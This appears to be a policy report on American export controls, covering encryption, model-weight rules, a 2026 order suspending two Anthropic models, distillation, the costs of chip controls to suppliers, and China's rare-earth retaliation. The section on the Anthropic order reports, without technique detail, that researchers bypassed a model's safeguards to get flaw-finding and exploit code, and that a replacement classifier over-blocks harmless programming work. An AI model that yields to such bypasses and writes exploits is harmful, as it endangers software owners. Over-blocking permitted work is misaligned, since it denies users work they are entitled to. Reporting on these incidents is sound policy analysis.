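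Strong encryption spread abroad despite American export controls. PGP, a free program for encrypting e-mail, reached foreign users over the internet soon after its release in 1991. Volunteers in Europe later rebuilt a newer version by scanning its source code from printed books, which the controls did not cover. According to Leung and colleagues, American companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales to foreign competitors.

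In 1996 the Clinton administration moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's dual-use list and began to allow longer keys. According to a later assessment quoted in an article from CEPA, a Washington policy institute, it did so because the controls had left internet users abroad less secure and hurt American competitiveness, "with little evidence that they were actually achieving their stated goals". By 2000 the government had dismantled most of the remaining controls. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted weak export-grade keys and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

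Woodward and Rogoyski draw the usual lesson that export controls work poorly on software people can copy and share for almost nothing. This lesson applies to open-weight models much better than to closed ones. An encryption program has to run on the user's own computer, so selling it abroad meant handing over a copy, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI sell answers from models that stay on their servers. A good programmer could also write strong encryption from a published description, but nobody can recreate a leading model that way without a great many chips. Foreign users who lose access to a leading model therefore need a substitute that someone else has already trained.

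### Weights in the diffusion rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the first American attempt to control models. It created an entry on the Commerce Control List, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

The number measures the computation used to train a model. About 25,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed would need nearly four months to reach it. BIS had used the figure in September 2024, when it proposed that developers report their largest models. CEPA noted then that, on public data, no model on the market appeared to exceed it. A threshold at that level would exempt existing models and cover the next generation. Officials could also apply it before anyone had tested what a model could do, since a developer knows how much computing it has paid for.

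The number of operations used to train a model is only a proxy for its ability. Better training methods produce a more capable model with the same number of operations, and a developer can improve a small model by training it on a larger one's answers. A fixed threshold would have missed a growing number of capable models as these methods improved.

BIS left out open-weight models partly because of the exclusion for published material. Officials also doubted that a restriction would do more good than harm. In July 2024 another Commerce Department agency had advised against restricting the open models then available, but wanted to keep the option in case hostile countries gained from them. Microsoft and Google argued that restrictions would damage international research, and Meta argued that they would deprive the United States of the chance to set global standards. BIS concluded that the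 benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since a rival could download a model at least as good. Each open model that beat the previous best would therefore have raised the level at which the control began.

The rule covered only weights that their owners already guarded closely. It would mainly have affected American companies that wanted to run their own best models in foreign data centres. This was never tested, because the Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, and did not replace it with another control on weights.

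### The order to Anthropic

Thirteen months later, the same administration went further than the rule it had abandoned. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards to prevent its use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations to help them defend software.

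At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required a licence before any export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, 2026, quoting a Bloomberg report). Foreign persons included people in the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, including some of Anthropic's own staff.

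The order took effect immediately. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

Officials had acted on a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read and repair a particular program, and that it had received only verbal evidence of the danger.

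Anthropic then gave the same tasks to eight other models, and all of them could produce the same demonstration of an attack, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own, much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If it is right, the behaviour that prompted the order failed the test of foreign availability, because anyone in China could already get it from a Chinese company. The government's better argument is that a technique that unlocks a harmless task may also unlock a dangerous one, and that Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws better than any other model. Officials may also have acted because they feared a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos, according to a single-source report mentioned by Tech Policy Press.

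Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, had not reviewed the letter, according to S&P Global (2026). Just Security found it unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon.

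### What allies lost, and how access returned

The British government spent the following weekend asking the White House for an exemption. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reported that a source close to President Trump had told *The Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of one. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Politicians in Canada, France and the Netherlands also protested, and some called access to the best models "critical infrastructure", according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*.

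Woodward and Rogoyski describe businesses that had built the models into their work and had to stop mid-task. The immediate damage was probably modest, since the models had been on sale for three days and customers could go back to older ones. Organisations that used Mythos 5 to look for flaws in their own systems lost more, because nothing else did the job as well. Allied governments also learned that Washington could withdraw a model overnight without published criteria and would not exempt them.

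Access came back in stages:

- **26 June:** Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The approved organisations were American ones that run or defend critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time".
- **30 June:** Commerce lifted the controls on both models.
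- **1 July:** Fable 5 returned for users worldwide. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5, including for its foreign partners.

In return, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. It stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming work more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

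These classifiers let the seller of a closed model examine each request and refuse some, which no chipmaker can do with its chips. Anthropic's screening is imperfect because a request to find a flaw looks much the same whether the user wants to repair it or exploit it. Anthropic therefore blocks many requests that are probably harmless, and it keeps customers' data for 30 days to look for abuse. Even so, screening requests interferes with far fewer legitimate users than a ban on all foreigners.

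### Is using a model an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers Lutnick relied on. One lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm sees a factual basis for that concern in the models' reported hacking abilities, but no precedent for using it to restrict all foreigners.

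The harder legal problem is whether someone who asks a model a question and reads the answer has received an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the model's weights the best fit for export law because they are the technology itself. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect only foreign employees who work with them directly. He thinks some answers might also count as controlled technology, for instance if they contain information needed to build hacking tools. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify banning all use only if the safeguards could not be trusted to block them.

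The Harvard Law Review essay is more sceptical. A "release" of technology has to reveal it, and a user of Fable 5 sees neither its weights nor its design. Commerce might answer that a rival could reconstruct much of the model from enough of its replies. But the essay points out that a program in the form a computer runs can also be turned back into readable source code with effort, and under the regulations, showing that form to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export.

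In January 2026 the House passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that it also doubted BIS already had that power. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, and Commerce lifted it a week later. The table shows how far American law covers each form in which a model can cross a border.

| What crosses the border | What the recipient can do | Reach of American export law |
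|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Run, change and copy the model for good | Outside the regulations |
| Closed weights | The same | Listed in January 2025, abandoned that May |
| Access to a running model | Ask questions until the seller cuts off access | Claimed in June 2026, disputed |
| Answers | Use them, or train another model on them | Arguable for some dangerous answers |

The order showed that a government can stop the use of a closed model within hours, which it cannot do with chips already in a foreign data centre. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not submit their models for the voluntary review that the president established on 2 June. An export control used that way regulates American developers and affects foreign armies only incidentally.

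### Chinese models that anyone can download

The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and advertised it as having no borders. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) calls this the market's reply. Training such a model takes much longer than a day, so at most the timing and the slogan were a response to the order, but Z.ai had a product ready for customers who had just lost access to theirs.

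Such releases limit what the United States can achieve by withholding its own models. BIS has no authority over a model that a Chinese company trains and publishes, and the Chinese army has already issued procurement notices for systems built on DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models. American and British government testers found that Kimi K3 broke into a simulated company network without human help in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying, and anyone who holds the weights can usually train such safeguards away. Moonshot has since published a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

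Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to many different models. Its customers shop around, and its figures exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, but the growth still shows that many developers find the Chinese models good enough.

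They conclude that denying access is futile and that a ban on foreigners bars most engineers at American laboratories from using their own models, because up to 70 percent of the technical staff there were born abroad. That overstates the effect, since many people born abroad are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover. The argument that denying access is futile is strongest for tasks that an open model already does well, and weaker for the most advanced hacking, where the closed models still led.

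Woodward and Rogoyski note that China has its own export controls and might restrict access to its companies' future models, for example if somebody used one to attack Chinese interests. Copies already downloaded would still work.

### Distillation

A developer can also learn from a closed model without obtaining it. In distillation, the developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. If the answers include worked reasoning, the developer's model can learn some of the method as well as the results. No weights cross the border, and each answer is ordinary text like any customer buys.

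Distillation is especially attractive to a company short of chips because it is a way around chip controls as well as model controls. The American laboratory has already used the computing power needed to discover how to solve a problem, and the buyer pays only for a query to get the solution.

Distillation is also hard to detect. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, no more than a busy programmer might have, so a seller has to notice that thousands of apparently unconnected accounts are asking related questions.

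On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is not in itself illegal, and developers everywhere use it, often to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans that July. It is a standard technique, but that defence does not address the allegation about the use of false accounts.

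Sources disagree about how much of China's progress in AI comes from distillation. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters cites an unnamed American official as saying that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Each side has a motive for its account, since the official's implies that China's progress depends on American work and that the chip controls have not failed, while people close to the developers would rather credit the developers' own engineers.

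The second account seems more likely. A company that cannot already train a capable model gains little from a stronger model's answers, and DeepSeek's savings in memory and in communication between chips came from its own engineering. But even if distillation is only one factor among several, it could still save its users months of work. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of their training data came from American models, and the June order cut off two models for less than three weeks, which was too short to show how Chinese developers would manage without them.

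## What controls cost the country that imposes them

The order to Anthropic was short-lived, but the controls on chips and chipmaking machines have lasted for years. They reduce American companies' sales, which can also hurt those companies' workers, lenders and shareholders. They can also raise prices for Americans who buy foreign goods containing American parts. To judge whether a control is worthwhile, a government has to weigh these costs against the harm to the rival's forces.

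*Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict* (Alekseev and Lin, 2025) turns this comparison into a formula for how heavily a government should tax the export of a good that a hostile army might use. Alekseev and Lin work with taxes because a government can tax different goods at different rates, whereas a ban is all or nothing.

### A formula for an export tax

The basic model has two countries. Each government wants its households to consume more and its armed forces to be stronger relative to the other country's. An export tax makes the rival's weapons more expensive. But some of the exported goods return as parts of products that households at home buy, so those households pay more too.

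Military centrality is the share of a good's sales that ends up with the foreign military, directly or inside other products. Suppose that for every dollar of American chips sold to China, 5 cents' worth goes straight to the army. Another 30 cents' worth goes to a drone company that sells half its output to the army, so 15 cents' worth reaches the army inside drones. The military centrality of chips is then 0.20, and direct sales account for only a quarter of it.

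Distortion centrality is the share of an exported component's value that returns to the exporting country inside the goods it imports. If 40 cents of every dollar's worth of chips exported from the United States goes into laptops, and Americans buy a quarter of those laptops, the distortion centrality is 0.10. The measure also accounts for taxes already charged along the supply chain.

With the signs rearranged, the formula for the best export tax is:

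(τ − 1) ÷ τ = [T + F × (R × M − D)] ÷ σ

- τ is one plus the tax rate, so the left side is the tax as a share of the taxed price. A 25 percent tax makes up 20 percent of that price.
- T is the ordinary commercial gain from charging foreigners more for something they cannot easily get elsewhere. It equals 1 when there are no other trade taxes, and it would justify some tax even if war were impossible.
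- F is one plus the rival's import tariff on the good.
- R is the home country's defence spending divided by the rival's.
- M is military centrality and D is distortion centrality.
- σ is the percentage by which the rival's purchases fall when the price rises by 1 percent. It is high when the rival can easily find a substitute.

R appears because the governments in the model care about relative strength. Raising the price of the rival's equipment by 1 percent is worth as much to the home country as cutting the price of its own by 1 percent, and the saving from that cut grows with the home country's defence budget.

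Alekseev and Lin illustrate the formula with American chips sold to China. They suppose that about 20 cents of each dollar goes to the Chinese military and about 10 cents returns to the United States in electronics. The table shows the resulting tax, leaving out the commercial gain T and assuming China charges no tariff. In the 2018 figures they use, the American defence budget was about 2.9 times China's.

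| Fall in Chinese purchases when the price rises by 1% | Tax if the defence budgets are equal | Tax if the American budget is 2.9 times China's |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (few substitutes) | 7% | 47% |
| 3% | 3% | 19% |
| 6% (many substitutes) | 2% | 9% |

When China can get similar chips elsewhere, a tax mostly sends Chinese buyers to other suppliers, and the army pays little more than before. The best tax is therefore low, and it would fall over time if a control led Chinese companies to develop their own chips, as advocates of continued sales expect.

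The result is just as sensitive to the share of each dollar that reaches the Chinese military. Even with the larger American budget, the security case for a tax disappears if that share is less than about 3.4 cents. Alekseev and Lin's figure of 20 cents is an illustration, not an estimate. The small orders in Chinese procurement records suggest that the true figure for AI chips could be much lower, although they do not show how much civilian suppliers pass on.

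The United States cannot tax exports directly, and its tariff on H200s passing through the country is the closest it has come to applying the formula. If a government can only choose between free trade and a ban, Alekseev and Lin expect it to choose the ban when the ideal tax would be high enough.

### Which goods the formula picks out

Alekseev and Lin rank real goods by dividing each good's military centrality by its ease of substitution. They calculated this score for about 5,100 goods, using the Pentagon's purchases and the structure of the American economy. Data on trade with China would have misled them, because that trade already reflects the controls. In that data, American nuclear warheads would appear to have no military centrality for China, since nobody may sell them there.

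Aluminium powder ranks first, followed by warships and tanks. The ranking agrees fairly well with the European Union's list of dual-use goods. The lowest-ranked goods have about a 5 percent chance of being on the list, and the highest-ranked about 50 percent. The score accounts for 85 percent of the variation in the overall pattern, compared with 35 percent for direct sales to the military, but for individual goods it accounts for only about 6 percent. An official could use the score to decide which industries to look at, but not whether to list a particular product.

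Semiconductors are in the highest tier of the EU's list of goods that Russia needs on the battlefield, but their average score in Alekseev and Lin's model is only at the 74th percentile. Radio electronics, in the second tier, are at the 95th. Alekseev and Lin explain that an army can often use civilian chips instead of military ones and can easily stockpile them. They add that Nvidia's AI chips may still be a chokepoint for innovation, which their model leaves out.

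### Acting alone, with allies, or at home

Alekseev and Lin then simulated a contest between the United States and China, with the rest of the world neutral. The table shows how much each policy would shift the balance of military strength.

| American policy | Gain in American strength relative to China's |
|---|---|
| Export taxes on sales to China, acting alone | 1.7% |
| The same, if China can raise taxes to protect its defence budget | About 0.3% |
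| The same, with resale through third countries | Less than half as much as without resale |
| The same, once both sides have used up their military stockpiles | About twice as much as with stockpiles |
| Export taxes set jointly with allies | About three times what China can achieve with its own export taxes |
| Subsidies for American defence production | About 11% |

China would gain 2.1 percent by taxing its own exports, more than the United States would gain by acting alone. If allies joined the United States, the US gain would be larger than China's, because China could no longer buy the same goods from Europe or Japan.

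The second row matters most for AI chips. The main simulation assumes that the Chinese military gets a fixed share of household budgets. If Beijing can change that share, most of the harm falls on Chinese households, and the military loses little. Beijing could shield the military from a chip shortage in the same way.

Subsidies have a much larger effect than export taxes because American weapons consist mostly of American goods. A subsidy therefore makes those weapons cheaper directly, while an export tax affects only the foreign part of what the Chinese military buys. The subsidies would cost American households about 0.7 percent of their consumption. China could also subsidise its own defence industry, for a gain of about 5.5 percent.

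The export taxes, by contrast, raise American welfare by about 0.2 percent. Roughly four-fifths of the gain comes from higher consumption, because foreign buyers pay part of the tax, and the rest comes from greater security. The taxes raise the American chance of winning a conflict by only about 0.03 of a percentage point, compared with 0.2 for the subsidies.

A ban brings in no revenue, so the United States would lose most of that benefit, though it would also deny China more goods. In the basic model, companies sell at cost, and their workers move to other jobs when exports fall. Nvidia earns about 75 cents of gross profit on each dollar of sales, so losing a customer costs it much more than it would cost a company in the model.

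Another weak point is how Alekseev and Lin estimate the value of winning a war. They infer it from defence budgets, reasoning that a government that spends so much on preparing for war must value victory highly. Their main figure for the United States is 2.5 times its annual economic output. If they ignore existing stocks of weapons, the figure falls to about a third of annual output. They also assume that controls do not affect the probability of war.

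The model's largest omission for AI is innovation, because it assumes that technology stands still. American officials hope that chip controls will slow Chinese research, and American companies warn that lost sales will slow their own, but the model cannot be used to test either claim. It is better evidence about the value of allies and the damage resale does than about how strict a control on AI chips should be.

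### What happened to American suppliers

In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) measured what controls cost American suppliers. They collected the dates on which BIS added Chinese companies and institutes to its restricted lists, and used a database of business relationships to identify their American suppliers. They compared these suppliers with American companies of similar size in the same industry that exported to China but not to anyone on the lists.

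They looked at 156 suppliers between 2010 and 2022 and estimated how each supplier's share price would have moved with the market if BIS had not listed its customer. They also followed companies' business results from three years before a listing to three years after.

| Supplier's result | Change after BIS listed a Chinese customer |
|---|---|
| Share price, over about 20 days | Down 2.5% |
| Revenue | Down 8.6% |
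| Operating profit | Down by a quarter of its average level |
| Cash flow | Down by a fifth of its average level |
| Employees | Down 6.6% |
| Capital spending | No significant change |

Using confidential loan records, Crosignani and colleagues found that banks also made fewer fixed-term loans to affected suppliers, charged them higher interest and gave them less time to repay. The suppliers' credit lines did not change.

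The fall in share prices cost the average supplier $857 million in market value. Crosignani and colleagues multiplied that average by the number of suppliers to get a total of about $130 billion. This total covers one-off losses over more than a decade, so it is not an annual cost. It also reflects what investors feared, which may include further controls that never came. The results for revenue and jobs measure harm more directly, but they exclude 17 cases in which the first listing was not the one that hurt the supplier's share price most. The researchers report similar but less precise results with those cases included.

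Suppliers lost more business than the law required. They ended relationships with unlisted Chinese customers 50 to 75 percent more often than comparable companies did, and started fewer new ones. Some probably feared that an unlisted customer would resell to a listed one. Over the next three years, the suppliers did not gain enough customers in the United States or allied countries to make up for those they lost.

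The Chinese companies adjusted faster. They found new suppliers in China, and sales rose at their existing suppliers outside the United States, especially those in US-allied countries. This is consistent with the simulations in which the United States acts alone, where its own companies lose sales and the buyer loses less because other countries keep selling.

The losses also reach savers. In *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found that mutual funds holding the affected suppliers' shares had lower and more volatile returns. The fund managers responded by selling shares in companies that export to China.

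These results concern restrictions on particular buyers. A performance threshold affects fewer American companies but closes the whole Chinese market to products that exceed it. The sample also ends before most of the boom in AI spending, so it provides little evidence about companies whose products have since become scarce.

### Nvidia's sales to China

Nvidia has more at stake in the thresholds than any other chip designer. In the year to January 2022, the last full year before the rules, it billed customers in China for about $7.1 billion, 26 percent of its revenue. It now counts customers by where they are headquartered, so later figures are not strictly comparable. The annual figures below come from the *Segment Information* table in Nvidia's accounts, and the quarterly ones from its report for the quarter to April 2026.

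| Period | Revenue from customers based in China | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | $12.3 billion | 20% |
| Year to January 2025 | $25.0 billion | 19% |
| Year to January 2026 | $19.7 billion | 9% |
| Quarter to April 2025 | $9.7 billion | 22% |
| Quarter to April 2026 | $4.6 billion | 6% |

Nvidia's Chinese revenue grew after the first controls, because demand for AI chips rose quickly and the company designed products to fit under the thresholds. It fell only after the US government stopped sales of the H20 chip in April 2025. Nvidia then took a charge of $4.5 billion, about a tenth of its revenue for the quarter, for H20s it could not sell and supplies it had already agreed to buy. The government allowed sales again that August, but sales under the new licences brought in only about $60 million.

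American controls caused only part of the decline, because Nvidia would have lost some of these sales to Beijing's policy even if American rules had been looser. The United States began to license small shipments of H200s in February 2026, but by late April Nvidia had earned nothing from them and did not know whether China would let them in. After the $2.4 billion of sales in the quarter to October, the company again left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026).

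### Do lost sales reduce research?

Chip companies spend heavily on designing a product before they can sell it, and they pay for that work with sales of earlier products. If a control takes away a large market, they may have less to spend on research, and the United States could lose the technological lead that the control was meant to protect. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank funded partly by technology companies, has warned of such cuts to research spending. Such forecasts depend on how closely research spending follows sales.

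Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers fell by half between the quarters ending in April 2025 and April 2026, while its research spending rose from about $4.0 billion to $6.3 billion. Research spending might have grown even faster with more Chinese sales, but probably not by much. If Chinese customers had still provided 20 percent of revenue in the later quarter and sales elsewhere had stayed the same, Nvidia would have taken in about $14.7 billion more. It spent 7.7 percent of its revenue on research that quarter, and at that rate the extra revenue would have paid for another $1.1 billion of research.

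In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share repurchases, about three times its operating expenses, so it can easily pay for any research it considers worthwhile. It may have less reason to design chips for Chinese customers, but little of its research was specific to China, since the H20 was a cut-down H100.

Supporters of controls also reply that other customers bought the chips China could not. Nvidia's revenue from American customers rose from $25.7 billion to $63.8 billion between the two April quarters, and its total revenue doubled in the year to October. When factories cannot make enough chips for everyone, selling fewer to China frees capacity for other buyers. The January 2026 rule protects American orders for the same reason.

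This reply is convincing for Nvidia's newest chips and probably for high-bandwidth memory, which is also scarce. It does not apply to finished goods designed for China, as the H20 charge shows. It also depends on the boom in data-centre spending. If American companies cut back, Nvidia would have unused factory capacity, and Chinese orders would again be extra revenue.

Many other suppliers have no such queue of customers. The suppliers that Crosignani and colleagues studied, mostly in electronics and industrial machinery, did not replace their lost Chinese customers within three years. They had less cash and more expensive loans, so they had good reason to cut research. Crosignani and colleagues did not report whether the suppliers did so, but their steady capital spending suggests that they had not given up on long-term investment.

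Toolmakers fall somewhere between Nvidia and these suppliers. The AI boom leads chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States to buy more of their advanced machines, which replaces some of the sales lost in China. It replaces fewer of the lost sales of machines that make older chips, because China is building many of the factories for those chips to become self-sufficient, and nobody elsewhere needs to build them instead. Toolmakers cannot replace lost repair work at all, because a company that may not service a machine in Shanghai has no other customer for that service.

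Where allied rules are looser, a Dutch or Japanese toolmaker that wins an order earns money for research and learns from the customer's problems. An American competitor can therefore fall behind even if its total sales hold up. Matching controls would remove that disadvantage, but toolmakers in all three countries would then lose Chinese revenue, which makes up about a fifth of ASML's sales. If lost sales reduce research anywhere in the chip industry, they are more likely to do so at the toolmakers than at Nvidia, and China would take longest to overcome the toolmakers' lead.

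## How China's control of minerals limits American controls

When a government imposes a control, its companies can lose supplies as well as sales, because the other country may retaliate. China has no leading chips to withhold, but it refines most of the metals that go into strong magnets, radar and night-vision lenses. Since December 2024, it has repeatedly restricted exports of these metals in response to American chip rules and tariffs. The United States has lifted or suspended several of its own controls, at least partly to maintain its supply of the metals.

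### Weaponised interdependence

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that global networks often leave one side far more exposed than the other. Many scholars of trade had expected countries that depended on each other to avoid coercion, since both sides had something to lose. But banks and companies prefer to join networks that others already use, so most traffic ends up passing through a few hubs. A government with legal power over a hub can collect information from it (the "panopticon effect") and shut its adversaries out (the "chokepoint effect").

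"Weaponized Interdependence" uses SWIFT, the service that banks use to send each other payment messages, as its main example. The United States and its European allies could search SWIFT's records and cut Iranian banks off from it. American agencies could also collect data from American internet companies, but they had no legal means of making those companies cut other countries off. A state therefore needs suitable laws and agencies as well as a hub. Some markets, such as oil, have no hub because there are too many sellers for any one country to control access.

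Farrell and Newman expected the targets of such pressure to reduce their dependence or turn the pressure back on the stronger side. China has done both. After the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018, Beijing began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. It could also use its own near monopoly on rare-earth refining. Fishman, writing in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026, argues that leading a market is not enough to control a chokepoint. He compares Nvidia's share of the AI chip market, more than 85 percent, with China's roughly 90 percent share of rare-earth refining.

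China has had a general export control law since 2020, so it also has the institutions the theory requires. Its licensing system may provide some of the panopticon effect, because officials who ask about end users can learn which foreign factories depend on Chinese metals.

Farrell later described the change in *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, a post in the newsletter Programmable Mutter about a 2025 essay he wrote with Newman. They argue that the United States must adapt to a world in which other countries have chokepoints too. They quote Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, who said in June 2025 that China had "cornered the market" for rare earths.

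### What the minerals are for

The table's shares for gallium and graphite come from The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), and the share for rare earths comes from Fishman. The other two shares are approximate and vary from year to year.

| Material | China's share of world supply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | 99% of primary low-purity output | Radar and radio chips, power electronics |
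| Germanium | About 60% of refined output | Infrared lenses, optical fibre |
| Antimony | About half of mined output | Flame retardants, lead-acid batteries, ammunition |
| Graphite | About 80% of natural output | Batteries, furnace parts |
| Rare earths, a group of 17 metals | About 90% of refining | Magnets, lasers, heat-resistant coatings |

An AI processor is made of silicon, so a ban on these materials would not directly stop TSMC from making Nvidia's chips. A ban would affect chipmakers more through their equipment, which uses rare-earth magnets in the motors that position each wafer.

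Arms makers depend on the minerals more directly. Modern radars use gallium chips, and many heat-seeking sensors have germanium lenses. Dysprosium and terbium, two rare earths, keep magnets working at the high temperatures inside a missile or an electric motor. AlterNet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026) warned that if the suspended Chinese controls return, they could halt production of everything from smartphones to F-35 fighters. That is a worst case, since manufacturers hold some stocks, but a factory that runs out of magnets can't finish its motors, however little the magnets cost.

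### The gallium ban and the magnet shortage

On 2 December 2024 the Biden administration restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment. The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM, 2024) banned the export of any dual-use item to American military users. It also stopped exports to the United States, "in principle", of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials. Superhard materials include synthetic diamond and cubic boron nitride, according to Chemistry World.

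China's ban was evaded through third countries, as American chip controls are. Reuters found in customs records that the United States imported about 3,800 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025, far more than usual.

The next measure did more damage. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep tariffs on most of the world, China began to require export licences for seven medium and heavy rare earths, including samarium, dysprosium and terbium. MOFCOM's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025) applied to exports to every country. It took effect immediately, and China cited national security and non-proliferation as its reasons (Sopcisak, 2025, *China Imposes Export Controls on Medium and Heavy Rare Earth Materials*). Slow approvals were enough to cause a shortage. In May, Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week because it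 had run out of rare-earth magnets.

Late that month BIS told the main suppliers of chip-design software to stop selling to China. This was a strong control by the standards of the narrow argument, since three companies supply most of the software for designing advanced chips and China had no good substitute. BIS lifted it about five weeks later, in early July, after Beijing promised to approve more rare-earth licences. Allowing Nvidia to resume selling its H20 in China that summer was reportedly part of the same bargain.

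### The affiliates rule and China's reply

On 30 September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed parties. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) explains that the rule counted indirect stakes and added together the holdings of different listed parties, so it would cover a company owned 30 percent by one listed firm and 25 percent by another.

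The rule was technically reasonable, because exporters can check ownership more easily than use. A listed firm could escape it by cutting its stake to 49 percent, but would have to give up control or find a partner to hold the remaining shares.

China announced its broadest mineral controls on 9 October, nine days after BIS published the Affiliates Rule, and they used several American methods. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export certain products if listed Chinese rare-earth materials made up at least 0.1 percent of their value, or if the products were made with Chinese rare-earth technology. According to a translation by CSET (2025), foreign exporters would also have to give the next recipient a declaration of compliance. China would generally refuse licences for exports to companies at least half owned by a party on its restricted lists, the same threshold as in the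 Affiliates Rule. Officials would decide case by case whether to license rare earths for making advanced chips or for AI research with potential military uses.

Other notices published the same day added five more rare earths, along with battery and graphite materials. Regulations this detailed take longer than nine days to write, so the Affiliates Rule probably affected their timing more than their content. Trump threatened an additional tariff of 100 percent. On 30 October he met Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, and they agreed to a truce.

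### What each side suspended

Under the truce, each government paused some of its measures for about a year but did not repeal them. The table shows their status in early December 2026.

| Measure | Issued | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese ban on dual-use exports to American military users | December 2024 | In force |
| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
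| Chinese licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| Chinese ban on dual-use exports to 16 American entities | April 2025 | Suspended until January 2027 |
| American Affiliates Rule | September 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Wider Chinese rare-earth controls | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

China kept the two measures that most affect arms makers. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that China never lifted its ban on exports to military users. Dysprosium and terbium still need case-by-case licences, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China can therefore slow shipments of magnets without breaking the truce.

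The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) scheduled the Affiliates Rule to return automatically on 10 November 2026. The day before, it extended the suspension by two months, and it had made no further change by early December. BIS did not identify a fault in the rule or mention China in either of its notices. In the first, it said only that it would continue to evaluate American security and foreign policy interests. It also estimated that the suspension would save companies 245 licence applications in a year.

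The suspension has probably weakened the rule. Listed companies have had more than a year to rearrange their shareholdings, while exporters have had to prepare for a rule that may return at two months' notice or not at all.

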